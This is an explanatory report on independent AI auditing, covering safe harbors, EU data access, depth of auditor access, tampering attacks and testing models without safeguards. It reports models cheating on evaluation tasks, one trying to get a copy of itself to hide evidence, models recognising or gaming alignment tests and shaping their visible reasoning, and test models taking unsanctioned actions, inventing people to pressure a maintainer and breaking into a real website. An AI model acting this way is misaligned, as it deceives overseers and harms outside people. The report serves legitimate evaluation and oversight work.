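An open letter signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates accompanied the paper in March 2024. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two requests, a legal safe harbor and "more equitable access" by having independent reviewers, rather than the companies, judge researchers' applications.

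OpenAI had already widened its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper. The paper's summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes OpenAI and Cohere as partial exceptions to the general pattern, but says the scope of their protections was still unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection, although many prominent AI companies had pledged at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

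### How much do the rules deter?

The case for a safe harbor depends on three claims: that good-faith tests break the rules, that fear of bans deters people from running them, and that companies' own access programs are a poor substitute. Many audits, including most of journalists' audits of chatbots, never ask for forbidden content. But an auditor testing whether a chatbot will write convincing lies about an election has to ask it to write some.

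The evidence of deterrence is thinner. Longpre and colleagues drew it from informal discussions among themselves and with other colleagues. They describe researchers who test text instead of more disturbing images, or who share a sensitive finding only with close contacts, because they are unsure how a company will react. But they also acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely, and Harrington and Vermeulen thought enforcement rates seemed quite low. Researchers have also published a great many jailbreaks. However, Longpre and colleagues' sample is biased toward understating deterrence, because it includes only people who went ahead with safety research and leaves out anyone the rules put off entirely. The rules probably do deter some research, but nobody has measured how much.

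Several companies run programs that offer researchers free or cheaper use of their models, so they can answer that researchers may apply for access. One objection is that this lets the company being audited pick its critics. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and that applicants without connections might never get a reply. They accept that a backlog and too few staff may be part of the cause. Even if nobody intends to keep critics out, a slow program is a poor basis for auditing a product that millions of people already use.

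### Telling a researcher from an abuser

A better objection to a safe harbor is that companies often cannot tell whom they would be protecting. A researcher checking whether a model will help write malware sends the same messages as a criminal who wants malware. Harrington and Vermeulen acknowledge that from the developer's side the two "look the same". Monitoring can also catch abusers, as when OpenAI and Microsoft detected a hacking group by watching what its members asked. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to avoid suspension, abusers would claim it too.

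Longpre and colleagues have a good answer to the concern that abusers could exploit a legal safe harbor. A court hears a lawsuit after the event, so it can examine what the person did with the results, whether they reported the flaw and whether they harmed anyone. Protection depends on conduct rather than credentials, so abusers gain nothing by claiming good intentions. A company's promise not to sue would not cover criminal liability. Generating certain images is a crime in some places regardless of motive, and only governments can protect researchers there.

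Judging conduct afterwards works less well for account suspensions. A company that suspects abuse has to decide quickly, and it cannot take back dangerous instructions once its model has written them. The risk depends on the test. A model that writes a false claim about a polling place for someone posing as a researcher has done little harm, but the harm from detailed help with a biological weapon could be serious. A sensible safe harbor could therefore be broad for most subjects and require advance approval for a few.

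Longpre and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to have universities, nonprofits or a public body approve researchers in advance. Each of these partners would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse the company traced to those keys. Meta has used a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. But a company may accept only a few friendly partners, so they suggest that the National AI Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers access to computing and models, help choose them. Freelance reporters and small newsrooms might still find no partner willing to take responsibility for them.

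The other remedy is an appeal after a suspension, with published criteria, a deadline and ideally an independent reviewer. This costs the company less and requires no prior approval, but the researcher loses access during the appeal. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend a faster appeals process for researchers.

Companies have shown that they can suspend their usual rules for a limited purpose. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a large public red-teaming event through interfaces that did not ban people for inappropriate prompts. The organizers provided secure laptops and a process for reporting flaws. Because the event was supervised, it is a weaker precedent for someone testing alone.

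### Europe's right to data

European anti-hacking law gives researchers no general safe harbor either. It leaves such protection largely to member states, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists a Latvian consultation that August on protecting security researchers. But Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines, gives some researchers a legal right to companies' data.

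The right applies to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), a "vetted researcher" can request non-public data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections, or the company's measures against them. A national regulator, rather than the company, decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, show that they need the data they request, and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

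The law uses EU copyright law's definition of a research organization: a university, institute or other body whose main purpose is research or teaching, working not for profit or in a recognized public interest. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that this may exclude groups that also do advocacy. The definition also excludes most newsrooms. Article 40(12) is open to more researchers, but covers only data that is already publicly accessible on the service. Researchers at nonprofit bodies can use it, so a nonprofit newsroom studying a systemic risk might qualify, while a reporter at a commercial newspaper would find it harder to show independence from commercial interests. Journalists can also work with academics who hold vetted status, within the limits on sharing the data.

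Enforcement has so far concentrated on public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to access this data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The detailed procedure for requesting non-public data took effect only in late October 2025.

Stanusch and colleagues explain that the law's moderation rules were written for content that users post, whereas a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. They still treat Copilot as covered where Microsoft has built it into Bing, a designated search engine. Harrington and Vermeulen think the same reasoning could extend to AI features in Google's and Meta's large services. Two nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have tested the idea by asking Microsoft for data under Article 40(4), including data on how the public uses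 Copilot. These data could show how many voters received a wrong answer.

A chatbot offered on its own comes under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it, however many people use it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold for designation. The Commission could designate the whole chatbot or only the search feature. Designating only search would leave out conversations in which ChatGPT answers without searching the web. Even if the whole chatbot were designated, researchers would gain a right to data but not permission to jailbreak the model, so OpenAI could still suspend the accounts of those who tried.

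## How much access an auditor needs

An auditor who is allowed to test a model may see only its answers, or she might also see its internal calculations or the company's own test results. She might have three days or three months. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access as three separate quantities: depth of access to the model, company information, and time. The paper is about testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but the division works for other audits too.

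Having a lot of one kind of access does not make up for lacking another. Reporters had Rotterdam's welfare model but couldn't measure its errors. In Amsterdam they never ran the model, but they got its error rates from the city's totals.

### Depth of access to the model

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. This is enough to test whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, treats similar people differently or is vulnerable to a known jailbreak. Charnock and colleagues also count as black-box some access that ordinary users do not get. The company may show the auditor the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. It may also supply copies of the model saved at different stages of training, or versions with safeguards removed. This additional access helps an auditor tell whether a model that fails a dangerous task is unable to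 do it or is refusing.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings. Output probabilities show how likely each possible next word was, so the auditor can see how close the model came to a different answer. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the auditor picks, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. It also shows whether customers with fine-tuning access could undo the model's refusals. If the auditor can see how each filter responded, she can tell which one blocked a request.

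White-box access lets auditors inspect the whole model, including its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for each input) and its gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or to the model would alter the result. Auditors can use gradients to search for failures systematically instead of guessing at prompts. They can also examine activations to look for knowledge that the model has but does not show in its answers, and sometimes for the cause of a failure.

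Researchers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as white-box. If an audit report mentions only "grey-box access", readers therefore can't be sure what the auditor could do.

### Company information

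Charnock and colleagues sort company information into four kinds and describe three amounts of each. In the table, "dual-use" material is knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as virology.

| Kind | Question it helps answer | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | What harmful knowledge might the model have absorbed? | Dual-use topics included, sources excluded | Share of dual-use data, estimate of what got past the filters | Full breakdown, controlled searches of the data |
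| Deployment | What can the finished product do, and under what instructions? | System prompt, tools, permissions | Non-public tool configurations, settings for generating text | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal tests | Do the company's results support its claims? | Assurances about results | Methods, sample sizes, margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
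| Safeguards | Where are the gaps? | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Design and error rates of filters | Filter thresholds, safety training data, direct access to filters |

Information about how a system was built and tested mostly helps auditors decide where to look. As Casper and colleagues point out, an auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group produced the training data knows which social biases to test for. An auditor who has read the company's internal test results can focus on what the company did not test.

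At the minimal level of access, auditors must take a lot on trust. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist". METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Such an assurance is weaker evidence than a transcript because the auditor cannot check it, but it puts the company on record.

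A company can also give an auditor too many documents. Charnock and colleagues note that extra information loses its value when the evaluation period is too short to read it. Talking to staff may be quicker. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute wrote when it was about a year old, evaluators need regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff who know the most about evaluating the model. Those staff can explain, among other things, which techniques get the best performance out of it.

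### Time

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days, or about four weeks, as adequate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less mostly run tests they already have and find the obvious faults. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, repeat surprising results and fix their own mistakes. A bug in the test software, for example, can make a capable model look incapable.

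UK AISI's early plan shows what testing is possible in different lengths of time. Automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests that included manual work, such as developing new attacks on the safeguards, took one to two weeks. The most thorough tier, which involved outside experts and sometimes studies of how much the model helped people with a task, could take several weeks. The institute saved time by designing its experiments, and even drafting its reports, before it received the model.

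Long evaluations take up the company's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change in the meantime, so the evaluator describes a version nobody will use. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but it had no precise definition of "similar".

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three quantities into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

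| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with chain of thought, training-stage copies and versions without safeguards | Grey-box: output probabilities, fine-tuning, filter responses | White-box: activations, gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning |
| Company information | System prompt, topics in the training data, assurances about internal tests, design of safeguards | Detailed test methods, tool configurations and settings | Data breakdown, full internal reports, filter thresholds |
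| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

The levels are meant to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the Code of Practice requires but does not define. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways, and that they could judge companies' current practice only from public information.

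Even AL1 gives an auditor far more access than a journalist with a paid account has. The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" because it should add little security risk, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle that risk. AL3 is more speculative. As of January 2026, according to the paper, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, one that the public cannot download.

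The levels are useful shorthand, but they combine quantities that Charnock and colleagues deliberately separated. An evaluator might get fine-tuning access and a full set of internal reports but only five days, which fits none of the three levels. An audit report would be more informative if it stated the depth of access, the information provided and the number of days separately.

### The argument that queries are not enough

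Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access cannot support a rigorous audit. They start from the premise that there are far too many possible inputs to search, so an auditor who only sends queries may find failures but cannot prove that there are none. This is hard to dispute, although random sampling can at least put an upper limit on how often failures occur.

An auditor who can only query a system cannot study its parts separately. For example, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 2026 several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Filters screened each prompt, and the system either refused flagged prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered.

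Black-box results depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask. A company that knows the questions could correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also cannot reliably learn the cause of a failure by asking the model, because the reasons language models give for their decisions often do not match how they made those decisions.

The remaining premise is that deeper access overcomes these problems. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who can only query a chatbot can test whether it adjusts its answers to a user's politics by collecting answers and looking for a slant. With white-box access, she can also train a simple program to predict from the model's activations whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the predictions are no better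 than chance, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, and so is unlikely to adjust its answers to them. This would be stronger evidence than a set of balanced answers, but only if the program could have detected the information had it been there.

Casper and colleagues conclude that audits requiring more scrutiny need more access, both to the model and to company information. They call such access "necessary but not sufficient" for rigor, since audits also fail for other reasons, such as conflicts of interest. They also want the auditor's access disclosed in every audit.

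The claims about the limits of queries are better supported than the claim that deeper access helps. Much of the early evidence for the benefits of deeper access came from image-recognition systems and openly available language models. Auditors can also get some of those benefits without the company's help. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models and then tried on the closed ones.

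### How many queries it takes to find a rare behavior

Simple arithmetic shows how far queries can go. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its answers, the chance that an auditor sees no misbehavior in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one case, she needs that chance to be no more than 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

An auditor needs to send about 30,000 queries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 queries. With 10,000 queries, the chance is only 63 percent. The 26 questions in the 2024 election test could reliably reveal only faults that affect about 11 percent of answers or more.

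Rare behaviors matter because popular products answer so many questions. If a chatbot handled 100 million queries a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries would happen about 10,000 times a day. An auditor's software can send 30,000 queries fairly easily if the company doesn't limit the number, but a person or a program has to grade the answers. A person who spent a minute on each would need 500 hours.

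An auditor who can see a model's output probabilities can calculate how likely it is to give a particular answer. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the chance that the model will produce exactly that answer. If a harmful reply consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, each calculated given the tokens before it, the model will produce it on average once in 10,000 tries. Finding this out takes a single calculation instead of 30,000 queries.

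The shortcut works only for a specific wording of the question and answer. A model can give the same bad advice in thousands of ways, each with its own small probability, and the auditor can check only the phrasings she thinks of. The calculation is even harder for models that reason in writing before they answer, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it.

The figure of 30,000 is also valid only if the auditor's queries resemble those of the users she is concerned about. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular phrase, she could send millions of ordinary questions without discovering this.

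### What altering a model reveals

The best evidence since 2024 for deeper access comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Casper also co-wrote the earlier argument. The paper compares prompt-only attacks with "tampering" attacks, which change the model or its internal calculations.

Researchers took Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge while leaving other abilities intact. They saved copies at several stages of training and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the lost knowledge with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, using a multiple-choice biology test to measure it.

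The original model answered 70 percent of the questions correctly. The most successful unlearning method lowered the score to 26 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The best of the five prompt attacks raised it to only 28 percent, so a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was practically gone. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66 percent.

On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then ran a harder check with a UK AISI prompt attack that only team members affiliated with the institute knew about. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The only unlearning method that largely withstood fine-tuning also left its models barely able to write fluently.

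The fine-tuning was probably too brief to teach the models new biology, so it more likely uncovered knowledge they already had. Even the shortest version, a single update to the model, raised scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results helped predict how badly a model would do against new prompt attacks. Adding them to the results of other prompt attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes from 0.77 to 0.83, a modest but useful gain. In a smaller experiment on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to be more effective than prompt attacks, but the sample was too small to show whether results from one kind of attack reliably predicted results from the other.

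All the models in these experiments were variants of one small model. Most of the 65 were successive copies from the same eight training runs, so they count as far fewer than 65 independent cases. *TamperBench* (2026) has since extended this kind of testing to 21 openly available models and nine ways of tampering with them.

Anyone who downloads an open model can alter it, so tampering tests measure a risk that already exists. Users of a closed model usually can't alter it, so the tests give a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its risk. If hazardous knowledge remains in a closed model, someone may eventually steal the model or find a prompt that brings the knowledge out.

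### When queries are enough

*Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, examines the minimum access an audit needs. They argue that an auditor cannot tell from the training data alone whether a hiring system discriminates, because the same data can produce either a fair or an unfair system. Knowing the training procedure, or the model's design before training, is not enough either. When Twitter released its recommendation code, for example, people learned that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow, but they could not work out from the code alone how the finished system would behave.

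Auditors can answer such questions directly by testing the finished model, and Cen and colleagues think black-box access is in many cases "more than enough" for this. They compare such testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part. It also requires less technical skill from the auditor and reveals fewer of the company's secrets.

Most of what journalists want to know about chatbots concerns what the product tells people. Newsrooms have asked whether chatbots give voters the wrong deadline, and academics have asked whether they misstate abortion law or refuse election questions more often in one language than in another. For these questions, white-box access to the underlying model would add little and could even mislead, because the model is only one layer of the product.

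The comparison with crash tests works less well for dangerous abilities. Car engineers have a fairly good idea of which collisions to test, but nobody has a list of all the ways to get hazardous instructions out of a chatbot. An auditor may need only queries to check the claim "our chatbot gives the correct registration deadline", but queries are poor support for the claim "our model has no knowledge that would help a bioterrorist".

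Cen and colleagues accept that black-box access has limits. A person challenging an automated decision may want to know which of the developer's choices led to it, and querying the model will not reveal that. They therefore suggest combining access to the finished model with limited, carefully chosen company information. Their position is close to that of Casper and colleagues, since both would let the purpose of an audit determine how much access the auditor gets. They differ more over the default, because Cen and colleagues worry that demanding full access from every developer would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation.

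Companies have an interest in keeping auditors' default level of access low. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Google had a point, because source code by itself reveals little about a trained model's behavior, but that doesn't justify denying auditors access to the trained model.

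### What outside evaluators have received

Outside evaluators of the leading models have often had much less time than the Code of Practice recommends. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. GPT-5 was an exception that year, since METR got access four weeks before its release.

Published accounts of 2026 releases give more detail about the depth of auditors' access than about how long it lasted. In June, METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its summary did not include the number of days. METR could query the final model and a version without guardrails, and could read the raw chain of thought. It also received a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. In Charnock and colleagues' terms,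 this was generous black-box access with some company information, and the list included no grey- or white-box access. OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and continued testing during that preview.

This access did not produce a clear measurement. METR estimates how long a person would take to do the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

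The information from OpenAI was more revealing. The company told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including the model's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents. But it warned that if later models appeared to behave better, they might only have become better at evading the company's monitoring. METR called this "impossible to validate" through traditional pre-release testing, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which no number of queries could replace.

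Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to review (METR, 2026). For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the risk that AI could speed up AI research dangerously, Anthropic provided a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's case on that risk relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring, which an outsider could not have examined by querying the model.

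All of this depends on the company's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on its evaluations of models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download these models, so METR did not need the developers' consent.

Evaluators can test a closed model before release only if its developer lets them. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch, although the two had worked together before, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. People familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the decision had caused concern within the institute and the British government. METR, an outside evaluator, did test that generation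 of Claude models, and Anthropic said the findings were consistent with its own judgment that the risk from automated AI research was low.

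## Unfiltered access: testing a model without its safeguards

Unfiltered access is access to a model with some or all of its safeguards removed or switched off. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI supplied a version that had no guardrails and was unavailable to ordinary customers. Evaluators want unfiltered access mainly to measure dangerous abilities, and companies give it to few of them.

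### What "unfiltered" means

A helpful-only model answers any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that developers create such models through post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. A company can instead leave the model unchanged and switch off the filters around it, which evaluators often call classifiers. The model may still refuse some requests because its refusal training remains.

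A company can also show evaluators the model's raw chain of thought, which ordinary users see only in summary, if at all. Or it can let evaluators fine-tune the model without the content checks that normally reject examples as harmful.

People also call access "unfiltered" when a company doesn't screen users by who they are or what they ask about, which is separate from whether the model has safeguards. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can use a model with safeguards without much screening. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, got a version of GPT-6 Astra without safeguards because OpenAI had chosen it as a tester.

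Trusted-access programs loosen a model's safeguards for vetted users but don't remove them entirely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes such programs for biologists and security professionals. With the security program's settings, Astra completed 92 percent of requests for code demonstrating a software flaw, up from 2.4 percent, but it fully completed only 3.5 percent of a wider set of cyber requests.

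Advocates of unfiltered access argue that safeguards hide what a model can do. Safeguards can also fail, and attackers can bypass or remove them, so testing a model with them on may underestimate its risk. If trustworthy outsiders can hold the unguarded model safely, companies should let them test it.

### What refusals hide

One of OpenAI's tests of Astra consists of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how involved in creating a biological threat. OpenAI treats 80 percent, the score of an expert consensus, as a warning threshold. Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.33 percent), well below the threshold. But it had refused many questions or answered them only partly. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 54 (90 percent).

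The lower score counts the 16 refusals as wrong answers and the higher one counts them as correct, so neither measures what Astra knows. On its own tests, SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the total. Doing the same here would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, but this could also mislead if Astra tends to refuse the harder questions. A helpful-only model would answer the 16 questions, so auditors could score its answers instead of making assumptions about them.

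However, a helpful-only model may differ from the product in other ways. When OpenAI ran both versions on several tests of biological design, the helpful-only version did slightly better at predicting which viruses would enter which cells, but slightly worse at predicting how mutations affect a protein. These differences may be due to chance, or the extra training may have changed more than the refusals. A commenter on *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that editing refusals out of a model also made it more likely to state popular falsehoods. That is only one informal result, but it is a reason to test both versions.

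### Whether the safeguards hold

The public uses the product with its safeguards in place, so a company can reasonably object that a helpful-only model's score measures a danger its customers will never face. The strength of this objection depends on how well the safeguards work.

According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But for some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. More recently, four private red-teaming firms tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards stopped 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought the model should refuse, though it had noted of an earlier model that the answers that get through vary in how risky they are.

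A little arithmetic shows why even strong safeguards don't make the unguarded test redundant. Let b be the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and c the chance that the model can then do the harmful task. The attacker's chance of success is roughly:

b × c

A test with the safeguards on measures only the result of this multiplication. A success rate of 1 percent could mean that a fully capable model sits behind safeguards that fail once in 100 tries, or that the safeguards always fail but the model can rarely do the task. A reliable new jailbreak would raise the risk a hundredfold in the first case and not at all in the second. Testing the model without safeguards estimates c. That estimate may be somewhat too high for a real attack, because a jailbreak can make a model less capable. OpenAI checks for this loss of capability when it rates a jailbreak's severity.

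Some people also use models without the public safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies often run models internally before deploying internal safeguards. OpenAI says it required safeguards when its own staff used Astra, including monitoring whenever the model used tools. A claim about the public product would not cover internal use, with or without internal safeguards.

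### Matching the version to the claim

Meta complained that the 2024 election test had used a developer's API instead of the chatbot that voters would see. Evaluators of dangerous abilities have the opposite complaint, because the product's safeguards stop them from measuring what the model can do. Both complaints follow from the rule that auditors must test the version of the system their claim is about.

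In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI also asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring a capability, testing safeguards or comparing models, and to choose their setup accordingly.

| Claim | Version to test |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gives voters correct deadlines | The public app, with its usual instructions and filters |
| The safeguards stop people from getting weapons advice | The guarded product, under determined attack |
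| The model lacks the knowledge to help make a weapon | A helpful-only version with filters off |
| The model behaves well when the company's staff use it | The versions that staff use, with the internal controls in place |

Applying a test result outside the conditions of the test can make a product look worse than it is, as well as better. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on hacking tasks by attacking a planted decoy 55.4 percent of the time. OpenAI had deliberately picked the hardest tasks and run the model without its production safeguards, so reporting that ChatGPT cheats more than half the time would badly misuse the figure.

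The rule also applies to earlier versions of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development. Its example is a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### Who has received it

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared the highest level of access that eight developers had given outside testers. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai reported providing a helpful-only model or a base model, which has had no safety training. Google DeepMind switched off its filters for testers but went no further. The institute found no mention of outside testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba for the models it compared. Outsiders can't easily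 check the findings, because much of the information came from the companies' own survey answers and xAI did not name its testers.

Later reports give more detail about individual testers.

| Tester | Model | Access beyond an ordinary user's |
|---|---|---|
| Biology experts invited by OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Helpful-only version |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version; filters off for tests of ability |
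| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Raw reasoning |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Near-final version for three days, two of them with visible reasoning |
| Four red-teaming firms | GPT-6 Astra | Feedback on which safeguard blocked a request |

Unrestricted fine-tuning access is much rarer. None of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison reported giving it to outsiders. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI did its own fine-tuning to see how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. It then asked outside assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks, arguing that few organizations outside the big laboratories could run such experiments. The reviewers' advice changed the final procedure, but they still relied on OpenAI's experiments, which are weaker evidence than tests of their own would be.

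### Reading the model's reasoning

OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read reasoning traces in its evaluations since GPT-5. The traces can reveal sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and other deception that the final answer would not show.

When Apollo tested GPT-5.5, it told the model, in effect, that high scores might block its release, and the model answered correctly anyway. The answers alone were reassuring, but in 52 percent of those runs the traces contained moderate or stronger signs that the model recognized that its alignment was being tested, so its honesty may not have carried over to ordinary use.

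Reasoning traces may be getting less useful, however. When UK AISI instructed models on how to write their reasoning, Astra complied in 93 percent of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 percent. A model with that much control over what it writes could leave out incriminating thoughts. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, when asked whether it was in an evaluation, wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo Research (2026) also argues that evaluators need white-box access because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

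### When the unguarded model is the hazard

A model without safeguards can do harm if it leaks or if the tester misuses it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only model to assist a cyberattack. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think companies can manage the security risks with contracts, temporary accounts and controlled interfaces.

In July 2026, two respected testers had serious accidents. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times on seven models, with internet access and without the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and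 invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed the activity after about three days.

UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It blamed several things, including the open internet access, badly specified tasks and the lack of live monitoring, so it is unclear how much the missing filters contributed.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the other accident, at the security firm Irregular, which was also testing models with reduced safeguards. Irregular had meant to keep the test offline, but a configuration error left it connected. The target's made-up name happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site.

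These accidents weaken the claim that trustworthy outsiders can hold unfiltered access safely, because good intentions did not prevent them. They also show why such testing is valuable, since UK AISI learned that models would deceive real people without being told to. Testers who ask for a model without safeguards should therefore have to show that they can contain it. OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access.

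### What testers may publish

A detailed account of how a tester defeated a safeguard could help the next attacker, but a tester can report a great deal without giving instructions. SecureBio's scores show how Astra compares with its predecessor and are of little use to anyone planning an attack. However, readers cannot check the work because the prompts and answers stay private.

Secrecy also gives the company some control over what the public learns. OpenAI requires its outside assessors to sign nondisclosure agreements and submit their publications for approval. Its sample contract terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Companies don't normally release helpful-only versions, so under these terms the results could remain confidential even after the product launches. However, another excerpt from the sample terms lifts most confidentiality after two years.

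### Who counts as trustworthy

For closed models, the developer usually decides who gets unfiltered access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organizations that would assess its models from inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI under scoped access rules. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

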